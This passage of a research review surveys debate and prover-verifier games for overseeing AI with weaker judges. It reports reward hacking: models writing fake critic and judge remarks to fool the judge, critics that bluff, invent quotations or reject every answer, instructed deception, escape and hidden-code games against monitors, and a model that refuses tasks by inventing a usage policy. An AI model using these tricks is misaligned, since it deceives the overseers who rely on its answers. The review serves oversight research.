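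They used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new one. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added competition mathematics.

They score the judge with macro-F1, because a judge can get high accuracy by approving everything. For the verdict "correct", F1 is

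2 × right answers accepted / (2 × right answers accepted + wrong answers accepted + right answers rejected)

Macro-F1 is the average of the judge's F1 scores for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect". Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right and the judge accepts all 100. Its accuracy is 60 per cent, but its macro-F1 is only 0.375, because its F1 is 0.75 for "correct" and zero for "incorrect".

The table gives macro-F1, multiplied by 100, for four amounts of information. The first model in each pair plays and the second judges.

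| Task | Models | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
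| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

On code and logic, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points for the Gemini, Claude and larger Qwen pairs. It made no detectable difference for gpt-oss or the smaller Qwen pair. With a simpler prompt, debate's lead on code for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7 points, because the consultancy score improved while the debate score barely changed. Debate still scored higher on the programming problems when the judge had two independent consultants, so the extra computing used by a second player doesn't explain the result.

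For the three pairs that benefited from debate, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of right answers it rejected hardly changed. A critic can give the judge a specific reason to reject an answer, such as an input on which a program fails. Unlike the other two judges, Claude Opus 4.5 was too reluctant to accept answers in the first place, and the largest change in its verdicts was that it accepted more of the right ones.

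Almost all the benefit came from the first critique. In the pairs that gained, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the rebuttals in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. A developer who only needs a verdict could therefore stop after the first critique.

A commenter objected that macro-F1 favours judges who accept and reject about equally often, whereas consultancy leads judges to accept nearly every answer. Elasky and colleagues checked this for the larger Qwen pair on code. If the judge had guessed at random while accepting the same share of answers as it actually did under each method, debate would have scored only 1 point higher than consultancy. The observed difference was 14 points. Measured by accuracy, the gains for the three pairs were 8 to 11 points, so the improvement is real but smaller than the macro-F1 figures suggest.

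### What the mathematics problems added

Elasky and colleagues count mathematics as further support, since debate beat consultancy there for the larger Qwen pair and for gpt-oss. This brings the total to five of the eight combinations of models and task. The mathematics results look less favourable when compared with the first column of the table, where the judge saw only the answer. Consultancy, in which the judge hears the answering model defend itself, lowered every judge's score by 7 to 11 points, because the judges accepted more wrong answers. The gpt-oss judge scored 74.6 with a debate and 75.0 with only the answer, so debate beat consultancy there only because consultancy had lowered the score.

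Compared with showing the judge only the answer, debate clearly helped in four combinations, though by only 5 points for the larger Qwen pair on mathematics. This comparison is more relevant to developers who use a model to score answers, because they usually show it the answer without a speech defending it. On code and logic, the three successful pairs gained at least 15 points by this measure too.

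### The gap between critic and judge

Elasky and colleagues explain the split on code and logic with two conditions. The first is that the critic must tell right answers from wrong ones better than a judge who sees only the answer. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse at this than its judge, and the critic in the smaller Qwen pair was better by only 0.7 points.

The second condition is that the judge must check what the critic says. In transcripts where the judge reached the right verdict, judges in the successful pairs had worked something out for themselves 78 to 100 per cent of the time. The gpt-oss judge did so 67 to 82 per cent of the time without a critic, but only 16 to 31 per cent with one. The smallest Qwen judge also checked less with a critic. These judges summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

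Whether debate helped depended on how the critic compared with the judge. Being better at checking solutions than at producing them was not enough, since this was true of every player in the study, including those in the pairs that gained nothing.

The evidence for the second condition is weaker. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't separate their effects. In the successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 came within 3 points of the critic's, but this would also happen if the judge simply copied the critic. For the larger Qwen pair, Elasky and colleagues report that the judge's recall, the share of cases it classified correctly, was 88 per cent when the critic was right and 47 per cent when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is expected, since critics make more mistakes on harder problems, but they suspect the judge was mostly accepting the critic's judgments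 without checking them.

If so, the critic effectively decides the outcome, and the method's safety depends on the critic's honesty. These critics had no reason to be dishonest, because they could agree with a solution and received no reward for winning. The same commenter described the set-up as a grader with extra steps, not a contest. Opposition is meant to counter players who would mislead the judge, but this experiment had no such players.

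Opposition may even make the judge less accurate when both players are trying to help. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two strong models advised a weaker judge, either by debating or by working together to resolve their disagreement. The judge was more accurate in 10 of 12 conditions when the models collaborated.

Elasky and colleagues warn that their five pairings only support a hypothesis. A measure unrelated to success would still rank the three successes above the two failures one time in ten. The successful pairs also contained the most capable models, and every judge came from the same model family as its critic, so judge and critic may have shared blind spots. They recommend that developers measure the gap between critic and judge before relying on debate. Measuring it requires problems with known answers, which are scarce in the areas where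 developers most need help, such as research planning.

### Picking the best of many answers

Better verdicts don't rule out reward hacking in training. One way to look for it with little compute is best-of-*n* selection, in which a model writes *n* answers and the experimenter keeps the one the judge scores highest. Like training, this favours answers that score well, but it leaves the model unchanged.

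Arcadia Alignment, whose scalable oversight team studies debate training, applied the method to both players. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The judge, Qwen3.6-35B, replied "yes" or "no" to whether the solution was correct, and the probability it gave to "yes" was the score. If *N* solutions are ranked from worst to best, the chance that best-of-*n* selects the one in position *r* is

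(*r*/*N*)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)^*n*

With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has a 2 per cent chance of being selected when *n* is 1 and an 18 per cent chance when *n* is 10. The team then measured how often the selected solution was correct.

On ten programming problems, stronger selection by the judge alone raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this drop, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, an older set of grid problems, however, selection by the judge alone raised accuracy by about 20 points, so a weak judge can be useful even without a critic. On formal proofs, a critic helped but a rebuttal lowered accuracy.

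These results are preliminary. The main experiment covered only 28 problems, all chosen because Claude usually failed or struggled with them. The small accuracy gains from stronger selection in the programming debates weren't statistically significant. A second set of 30 randomly chosen problems showed similar trends.

Choosing the most damaging critique worked no better overall than using an ordinary one. A follow-up analysis in the comments found that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a good deal, while searching for the most damaging one added little in most settings. This suggests that the judge benefited mainly from more information rather than a stronger opponent. But the estimates become noisier as selection gets stronger, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

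One published example also shows how little the judge checked. A program had to calculate the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a branching path, but it used a wrong formula, which gives 6 for a path with a centre and two ends. A miscalculation in one critique also gave 6 as the true value, and the judge gave the program a 59 per cent chance of being correct. Another critique gave 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

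Arcadia Alignment presents the second critique as a successful counterexample, but the true value is 5, because it takes one move to reach the first end and then four more on average to reach the other. The judge rejected a bad program because of a false calculation, and it might also have rejected a good program because of a similar mistake.

The judge had to answer in one word, which partly explains this. Letting it reason first made little difference to the programming results, except that accuracy rose when there was no critic. Best-of-*n* is also a much milder test than reinforcement learning, in which Kenton and colleagues found in 2026 that models learned to fool the judge. Best-of-*n* selects answers one problem at a time, so it can't show whether a model would learn a trick that works on many.

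### When the overseer falls further behind

A judge that can handle today's players may not be able to handle the next generation. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how the chance of successful oversight changes with the difference in ability. They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength. If the overseer has rating *G* and its adversary has rating *H*, the overseer wins with probability

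1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

An overseer rated 400 points below its adversary wins one game in 11. The researchers gave each model a separate rating for each role in each game and compared these with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on which answers people prefer. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise with general ability, and level off once the model plays perfectly.

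The experiments used four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them. In debate, the judge is the overseer and the debaters are its adversaries. In the code game, one model hides a harmful function in a program and another inspects it. In the wargame, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates and decides whether the escape succeeds.

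| Game | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both sides improve, villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | The judge improves, debaters stay level | 51.7% |
| Hidden code | Both sides improve, the attacker faster | 10.0% |
| Wargame | The monitor improves, the escaping AI stays level | 9.4% |

The percentages for debate and the other three games aren't directly comparable. Debate's estimate of 51.7 per cent is far higher than the others, but it is barely above the 50 per cent a judge would get by tossing a coin. In the other games, an overseer playing at random would almost never win. In the code game, more capable attackers won more often mainly because more of their altered programs worked, not because they hid the changes better.

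The success rates in the table assume nested oversight. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model that checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Whether the extra steps help depends on who has the advantage in the game. Suppose game ratings rise point for point with general ratings, and the overseer's role is worth an extra 400 points. A single check of a model 400 points stronger then succeeds half the time. With one intermediate model, each check succeeds 76 per cent of the time, and both succeed 58 per cent of the time. Without the 400-point advantage, a single check succeeds 9 per cent of the time, and two checks in a row both succeed 6 per cent of the time.

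Engels and colleagues found that the success rate generally fell as the gap widened, even with the best number of steps. For debate, it approached 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing.

These estimates extend straight lines fitted to existing models and assume that the steps are independent. If all the models in a chain share a weakness, the first failure makes later ones more likely. The calculation also assumes that a model that loses one of these games is safe enough to oversee the next model, but catching a model in a game of Mafia doesn't make it trustworthy. The adversaries were ordinary models told to deceive, and Engels and colleagues note that using models trained as adversaries would make the test more realistic.

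## Training a model against a critic and a weaker judge

When a trick fools the judge during training, it becomes more likely on every later question, which doesn't happen in best-of-*n* selection. Training experiments can therefore show whether a critic still protects the judge after the model and the critic have both had time to learn the judge's weaknesses.

### Learning to argue an assigned side

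Arnesen and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate copies of itself on questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. Each debater defended an assigned answer. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had adjusted to imitate human verdicts from earlier debate experiments. Before this adjustment, it agreed with an unopposed consultant 72 per cent of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time.

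At each turn, the model wrote two speeches, and the software played out the rest of the debate after each one. Training then favoured the speech that left the judge more confident in the debater's side. The judge never changed, and the reward didn't depend on which answer was correct.

By the end of training, the debater won 67 per cent of its games against other versions of itself, up from 31 per cent, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training also made consultants more persuasive. The judge accepted their side 50 per cent of the time, up from 36 per cent, but its accuracy didn't improve.

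The debaters nearly doubled how much they quoted from the story. The consultants became repetitive, and 98 per cent of the quoted material in their second speeches had already appeared in the first. Arnesen and colleagues also tested the speeches on a second judge, GPT-4o. The debaters that did best with the first judge also did best with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation for consultants was only 0.51, apparently because they had partly learned the first judge's preferences.

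Rebuttals seem to have added little. The judge was right in 77 per cent of debates, and in 75 per cent of cases when it instead read speeches from two consultants who never saw each other's arguments. One-round debates, in which neither side could reply, worked as well as two-round debates.

Because the researchers assigned the answers, this experiment couldn't show whether debate teaches a model to give better answers. Testing that requires a game in which the model chooses its own answer.

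### How the training loop works

The DeepMind game of Kenton and colleagues, in which one model plays both roles, meets this condition. Each step of training works as follows:

1. The software takes a batch of mathematics problems and chooses at random, for each one, whether to train the solution or the critique.
2. To train the solution, the model writes several solutions to the problem and then, in its other role, one critique of each. To train the critique, it writes one solution and several critiques of it.
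3. The judge's eight votes on each exchange set the rewards, *r* for the answering model and 1 − *r* for the critic.
4. The training algorithm makes the better-rewarded solutions or critiques more likely. The judge stays the same.

The players used a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. Kenton and colleagues trained on half of them and tested on the other half. The judge solved 66.7 per cent of the test problems on its own. The answering model's accuracy started slightly below that and soon exceeded it.

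The study compared debate with two other ways of training the same model. In the baseline, the judge scored solutions without a critic. In the other, an automatic check against the reference answers set the reward, and the result gives a rough upper limit on what a judge could achieve.

### Measuring when the judge is losing

Like macro-F1, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) exposes a judge that simply approves everything. Kenton and colleagues used it to measure how closely the judge's verdicts followed the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one that guesses. If *TP* and *FP* are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and *TN* and *FN* are the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejects, then

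MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

Suppose the answering model gets 70 of 100 problems right both before and after it learns to fool the judge.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 63 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 9 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| All answers accepted | 72% | 92% |
| Judge's accuracy | 84% | 74% |
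| MCC | 0.61 | 0.29 |

The reward has gone up by 20 points although the answers are no better. The judge's accuracy has dropped by 10 points, while its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) has fallen by more than half. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a decline in the judge's MCC during training. The MCC also falls if a critic persuades the judge to reject right answers, so it can detect hacking by either player.

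### Debate against the unopposed baseline

Without a critic, the answering model's accuracy on the test problems rose at first, peaked at 72.6 per cent and then declined, while its reward kept rising. The judge's MCC fell steadily. With a critic, the MCC held up, and accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level. Training on the reference answers reached 77.3 per cent. Debate therefore closed

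(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45 per cent

of the gap between the unopposed baseline and training with the true answers.

That percentage is less certain than it looks because it is the ratio of two small differences. If debate's true peak were at the bottom of its 95 per cent range, 73.7 per cent, the same calculation would give 23 per cent. The debate figure pools four runs with different word limits and prompts, the baseline pools three, and the upper limit comes from one run. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87 per cent, but they acknowledge this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

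They consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak. A developer with an answer key could stop training the baseline when its accuracy peaks and end up only about 2 points below debate. Without a key, the developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and the rising reward makes it look as if training should continue.

Slower learning might explain part of the difference. To keep the two-player game stable, Kenton and colleagues made each adjustment to the model a quarter as large as in the baseline, and only about half of each batch trained solutions. A baseline with equally small adjustments might also have taken longer to find the judge's weaknesses. But accuracy in the debate runs levelled off about 40 per cent of the way through training and didn't collapse after that. Running the baseline with the smaller adjustments would help settle this.

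The players could also have cycled through the same strategies, as players in the inspection game do when each responds to the other's last move. Kenton and colleagues checked for this by matching players from each stage of training against opponents from slightly earlier and later stages. They found no clear cycles, though matches between neighbouring stages could miss a slow one. The critic seemed to stop improving about a quarter of the way through training, and the answering model at about 40 per cent.

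### What the unopposed model learned

In one published example, a boss puts letters numbered 1 to 9, in that order, on top of a secretary's pile during the day. The secretary always types the top letter. If letter 8 has been typed by lunchtime, how many different typing orders are possible after lunch?

The model treated each of the first seven letters as either still in the pile or not, and answered 2⁷, or 128. This assumes that letter 9 is always the first one typed after lunch. But the secretary may have typed it already, or it may arrive after some of the others are done. If *k* of the first seven letters are left, letter 9 can take any of *k* + 1 places in the order or already be typed, which makes *k* + 2 possibilities. Summing over all possible piles gives 704.

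This version of the game had no critic, but after its argument the model wrote remarks in the names of the critic and the judge, saying the critic could find no flaws and the judge would follow the logic easily. The real judge repeated the model's argument and accepted 128.

This kind of impersonation appeared in about 90 per cent of solutions by the time training was 30 per cent complete, and in almost all by 60 per cent. The model also wrote more authoritatively, took unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, similarly argues that when models learn from their own verdicts without an answer key, those verdicts don't reliably track whether an answer is correct.

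These tricks spread easily because they don't depend on the problem. A model can add a confident remark in the judge's name to any solution, whereas knowing how to count letter piles helps with few other questions. Kenton and colleagues found evidence for this by comparing rewards on training and test problems. When the reward came from the answer key, the model did much better on the problems it had trained on than on new ones, but the difference was much smaller when the reward came from the judge. Cutting the training set to a fifth of its size made the contrast stronger. A few problems on which the judge is easy to fool might therefore be enough to teach a model to fool it everywhere.

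Kenton and colleagues also tried two methods of reducing hacking without a critic, and both made it worse. In one, the judge compared two solutions and chose between them, often for reasons other than correctness, and the model learned to exploit this faster than in the baseline. In the other, the model had to write its solution in short numbered steps so the judge could check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower and then dropped quickly.

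### What the critic learned

With a critic in the game, the answering model stopped showing most of these behaviours, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The critic often found real errors. In one problem about the smallest possible value of an expression, the answering model calculated its answer at a point where the equation has only one real solution, although the problem requires three. The critic explained this in a few sentences, and the judge checked the claim and rejected the solution.

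The critic also learned to quibble. For instance, it complained that a problem didn't specify whether its numbers were real or complex. Such complaints won it a few votes but rarely a majority. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. Under the standard instructions, the critic was supposed to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. Under another version, it was supposed to argue against the solution whatever it thought. Both led to the same behaviour because conceding earned little reward under either.

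The game worked only because Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced its reward in proportion to any excess. The critic could still reason privately at any length. Kenton and colleagues report in their post about the work that in early runs without a limit, the critic won almost every game and accuracy collapsed. Even with a 150-word limit, the critic used bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game, but the accuracy of the solutions remained stable.

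Many training algorithms compare several answers to one problem and reinforce those with above-average rewards, which helps explain why accuracy would collapse. Suppose half the answers are right, and the judge, under the critic's influence, accepts 20 per cent of the right ones and 4 per cent of the wrong ones. The average reward is 0.12, so right answers average 0.08 above it and wrong ones 0.08 below, and the model still learns to answer correctly. If the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge rejects everything, all the answers get the same reward and the model learns nothing about which are correct. Any small remaining differences in reward may reflect the judge's quirks.

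A developer without an answer key could look for bluffing by tracking how often the critic wins, but a high win rate could also mean that the answering model makes many mistakes. Limiting the critic to 150 words also keeps it from fully explaining some errors. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training with current models to produce judge hacking by default unless the rules restrain the players.

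### A weaker judge and an extra turn

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. The judge could no longer solve most problems on its own and had to rely more on the players. The researchers compared the unopposed baseline, the game with a critique, and a longer game in which the answering model also wrote a rebuttal.

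The judge's MCC held up best in the longest game and worst with no critic, and solution accuracy followed the same order. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal produced an answering model nearly as accurate as training with the normal judge and no rebuttal. Adding a rebuttal did not help with the normal judge. Elasky and colleagues had found that rebuttals rarely changed verdicts in debates between untrained models, but they left open whether rebuttals might help during training. Rebuttals do seem to help during training when the judge is weak.

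The transcripts are less encouraging than the scores. With the weakened judge, the critic regularly invented quotations or falsely claimed that the answering model had misread the problem. The answering model used its rebuttals to accuse the critic, often in capital letters. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics when it saw a rebuttal, perhaps because the answering model could point out invented quotations. Kenton and colleagues call the improvement a tentative sign in favour of longer debates, though they say they had hoped for better behaviour in the later turns.

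### Players with instructions to mislead

To test whether the game can correct a model that starts out dishonest, Kenton and colleagues instructed the answering model to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake. At first it obeyed, sometimes clumsily. One solution included the line "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later in training, the model began to ignore the instruction, and its accuracy peaked at roughly the same level as without the instruction.

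The model also became honest when it was trained without a critic, so opposition wasn't the cause. The judge rewarded convincing solutions, and the model could convince it more easily by solving a problem correctly than by constructing a false solution. The critic helped later, when it kept the judge from becoming unreliable as it had in the main experiment.

In another test with the weakened judge, the critic also had instructions to mislead by attacking right answers and defending wrong ones. It learned to invent arithmetic errors and other flaws. Training didn't correct this, which is unsurprising because the critic's reward also favours successful attacks on right answers. The judge became less reliable, but the answering model's peak accuracy was about the same as in debates without misleading instructions.

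Dishonesty that comes from instructions is mild, since a model can stop following them. A model that learned to deceive in earlier training might be harder to change, but Kenton and colleagues leave testing this to future work.

### Does the critic have to learn?

A fixed critic could avoid much of this trouble because it never learns to exploit the judge. But Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that fixed critics worked no better than having no critic, and they concluded that the critic has to train alongside the answering model. Allowing draws didn't help either.

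This appears to conflict with the best-of-*n* results from Arcadia Alignment, where a critic chosen for its most damaging critiques did little better than an ordinary one. But the two experiments test different kinds of pressure. In training, the answering model can change its whole style to suit a fixed critic, and once it has learned which errors that critic misses, the critic no longer protects the judge from them. The evidence for this is weak because the fixed-critic runs were preliminary.

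Kenton and colleagues also tested how much the critic could improve by learning from the answer key, while keeping the answering model frozen. The critic learned reasonably well when it only had to say whether a solution was correct, but it made slow progress when it had to convince the judge of the correct verdict.

They suggest that the judge's votes may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may change its verdict too rarely. The rules of the game are probably another obstacle, because exposing a bad step doesn't show whether the final answer is right, and this judge can solve only two thirds of the problems itself. Ending the game with a ruling on the disputed step, as in the halving game, would be easier for the judge, but it would reject right answers reached by faulty reasoning.

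### A game where the critic took over

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained debaters on mathematics problems and found that the critic defeated the judge. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model, and the main judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from the harder levels of MATH, a widely used set of competition questions. One game ended after the critique. In a longer one, the answering model replied and the critic took the final turn.

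Accuracy rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both games ended above the baseline with no critic and below training on the true answers, the order one would hope for. But after about 50 steps of the longer game, the judge became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

The critic had learned to reject every solution, repeatedly calling them incomplete or inadequate without naming a real error. In the longer game, it often began by agreeing that a solution looked correct, then rejected it in its final message, when the answering model could no longer reply. The answering model still kept improving. The training algorithm compared eight attempts at each problem, so a solution that lost slightly less often than the others still earned a relative reward.

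The accuracy results can't establish that debate is better, because each set-up ran only once, with a single random seed, and the team had put more work into the debate prompts than into the baseline's. The critic's behaviour is stronger evidence, because it also appeared, though more slowly, with a judge that was a copy of the debaters' own model and was almost perfect at the start.

Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the game, under which the critic speaks last, gains whenever the judge rejects a solution, and has no incentive to be honest. They propose penalising the critic when the answering model shows that an objection is spurious or, as Irving and colleagues had suggested, having both players make their final statements at the same time.

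Kenton and colleagues instead point to the choice of task. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems and judge solutions to them, and they think this led the other team to weaken the model artificially by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (a few hundred words). An easy task encourages bluffing. A critic that objects only to wrong solutions can win at most 5 per cent of its games if 95 per cent of solutions are right, but up to 30 per cent if 70 per cent are right. The limit on reasoning may also have left the critic little room to find real errors.

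The task can't be the whole explanation, because the DeepMind critic also came to dominate the game on harder problems until the researchers limited the length of its critiques. Both games reward the critic for any rejection, deserved or not. Harder problems give it more real errors to find, and shorter critiques make bluffing harder, but neither removes the incentive to seek undeserved rejections. Running the DeepMind game on easy problems, or the Wells game on hard ones with a 100-word limit, would show how much each factor matters.

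### Whether the critic's honesty matters

Kenton and colleagues would accept a critic that lies, because developers would deploy only the answering model's first response. The results partly support this position. Accuracy rose in the Qwen runs while the critic bluffed, and the DeepMind solutions remained accurate while the critic shouted and quibbled. Training the answering model requires right answers to score better than wrong ones, and this can still happen with a dishonest critic if its true objections convince the judge more than its false ones.

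How the training affects the model as a whole is a harder question, because the same network produces both the solutions and the critiques. In their post, Kenton and colleagues argue that a model rewarded for cheating on tests may come to believe more generally that the ends justify the means, and they present debate as a way to catch such behaviour before training reinforces it. But the same concern applies to the critic, because training rewarded it for inventing quotations when the weakened judge believed them, and that habit could carry over to other situations where the model tries to persuade someone.

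A model that learns to bluff as the critic might not bluff elsewhere, because the instructions for its two roles differ. The DeepMind solutions became less manipulative under debate, which is some evidence for this. Researchers could check more directly by testing the trained model's honesty on unrelated tasks. Using a separate network for the critic would keep the critic's habits out of the deployed model, but it would double the memory needed.

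A dishonest critic also makes debate less useful after training. Kenton and colleagues suggest occasionally running the whole debate on a deployed model's answers to catch bad behaviour, and in the safety case by Buhl and colleagues, a research paper has to pass several debates before anyone relies on it. A critic that attacks every answer would raise too many false alarms for either purpose. Developers could train another critic for these checks, but the critic that learned from the answer key improved slowly, which suggests that this would be difficult.

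### Beyond mathematics

Brown-Cohen and Kenton want to use debate on what they call fuzzy tasks, such as open-ended research, good writing or maintainable code, where no program can check the result. Mathematics was a convenient test because the researchers could measure exactly how often the judge was wrong, but this also makes it an unusual case. A false step in a proof breaks a rule that everyone accepts, and a critic can point to that rule. If two models disagree about whether a research plan is promising, the judge may have no comparable fact to check, and the more persuasive model could win more often.

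Even in mathematics, a correct answer reached by bad reasoning counted as a success. In a research report, the reasoning may be most of what the reader needs. The gap in ability was also narrow, since the judge solved about 67 per cent of the problems and the model it oversaw reached about 75 per cent. Even training with the true answers added less than 3 points to that. The two models also came from the same family. These results don't show how debate would work with a judge that couldn't solve any of the problems.

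On a fuzzy task, developers would also be unable to use the MCC to notice that training has gone wrong, because it requires known answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a more powerful model, kept out of training, could replace the known answers while smaller models play and judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried a similar arrangement without a critic in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* and found that it can fail badly.

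One experiment used a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, to score answers to a wide range of requests, and trained small judges to imitate its scores. It then trained an answering model, Llama 3.1 8B, against each small judge and used the strong model to score the resulting answers. When the small judge scored without reasoning first, its scores rose during training while the strong model's fell, which revealed that the answering model was hacking the small judge. When the small judge reasoned first, both judges' scores rose.

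The apparent success came from a trick the answering model had found that fooled both judges. The model refused the request, invented a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and added an assessment calling the refusal appropriate. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the usual judge for a public set of creative-writing tasks. The small Llama model scored 89.6 per cent on those tasks, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2 per cent.

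The small judge had learned from the strong model's reasoning, so the two probably shared weaknesses, and a less closely related judge might have done better. But the trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. A critic might have pointed out to the judges that the policy didn't exist, but that would have helped only if they accepted its claim over the answering model's. Liu and colleagues discovered the trick by reading the outputs, where a person who had asked for a story could see that there wasn't one.

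## Training a model to give answers a verifier can check

Kenton and colleagues kept their judge fixed during training, so a trick that fooled it once could keep working. Prover-verifier games train the judge too. As in an interactive proof, a capable but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker, trusted verifier that an answer is correct. In these games both are models, and the verifier learns which arguments to accept by training on problems with known answers. No opponent argues against the prover, so the verifier has to learn checks that the prover can't fool.

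In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) designed the game for yes-or-no questions. The verifier is rewarded for giving the right answer, while the prover is rewarded when the verifier says yes, whether or not that is right. The two therefore cooperate when the true answer is yes and oppose each other when it is no. The researchers hoped the two would settle on a valid proof system, meaning one that is complete and sound.

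### Why the verifier has to commit first

Whether this happens depends on the order of moves. A move here means choosing a strategy for all problems, not sending a single message. Anil and colleagues prove this with a small game, shown here with slightly simplified numbers.

A digit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Only the prover sees it, and the verifier has to say how likely it is to be 1. The prover can send only the correct digit or a blank, so a "1" proves that the digit is 1. The prover chooses between sending the digit every time and sending a blank every time.

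The prover's goal is to raise the probability *p* that the verifier assigns to the digit being 1. Its loss is −log₂ *p*, which is 1 when *p* is 50 per cent and 6.64 when *p* is 1 per cent. The table gives the prover's average loss, assuming *p* stays between 1 and 99 per cent so that no loss is infinite.

| | Prover reports the digit | Prover always sends a blank |
|---|---|---|
| Prover commits first, verifier adapts | 3.33 | 1.00 |
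| Verifier commits first to believing only "1" | 3.33 | 6.64 |

If the prover commits first and reports the digit, the verifier learns to trust the reports, and the prover loses heavily whenever the digit is 0. If the prover always sends a blank, the verifier can only guess and is right half the time. The prover therefore sends blanks, and the verifier learns to ignore it. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic of spreading so much noise that nobody knows what to believe.

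If the verifier commits first to giving 1 per cent after any message other than "1", the prover does worse by sending a blank than by reporting the digit. It therefore reports the digit, and the verifier is almost always right.

The logarithm makes blanks better for the prover than reports. When the verifier adapts, its average belief is 50 per cent with either one, so a prover scored only on that average would gain nothing by choosing blanks.

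When both sides choose at the same time, the game has a useless equilibrium as well as the good one. If the prover always sends a blank and the verifier always says 50 per cent, neither gains by changing alone. Anil and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient training still reaches the good equilibrium in a version of the digit game, as long as the verifier learns much faster than the prover.

The verifier must also commit to a strategy before it sees the problem. Otherwise, when the answer is yes, it can choose the strategy "always say yes" without checking anything. The prover, the verifier and the problem can appear in eight orders, counting simultaneous moves. The equilibria match the valid proof systems exactly only in the two orders where the verifier comes first.

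### Attacking a verifier after training

A verifier can be accurate during training without checking anything, because it may have learned to recognise some habit of the prover's that reveals when an answer is wrong. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the trained verifier and attacked it, first by training the prover further and then by searching directly for messages the verifier would accept.

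One experiment used a grid of 100 red and blue squares that contained a single plus sign. The prover argued that the plus was blue. The verifier could examine only small parts of the grid, so it relied on the prover to tell it where to look. When the plus was blue, the prover learned to send its position. When it was red, the prover sent the position of whatever looked most like a blue plus, and the verifier rejected the claim.

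The frozen verifier accepted every true claim, and at least 99 per cent of the claims it accepted under attack were true. A verifier trained with an always-helpful prover failed completely, because it had never needed to check the prover's messages. These are best cases, since Anil and colleagues report the best of four training runs and the verifier's performance fluctuated during training. The task also has an obvious method of proof, pointing at the plus.

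### Helpful and sneaky provers

Three years later, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They used grade-school maths problems and models from the GPT-4 family. The prover had to find an answer and write a solution, and a much smaller verifier scored how likely the solution was to be correct.

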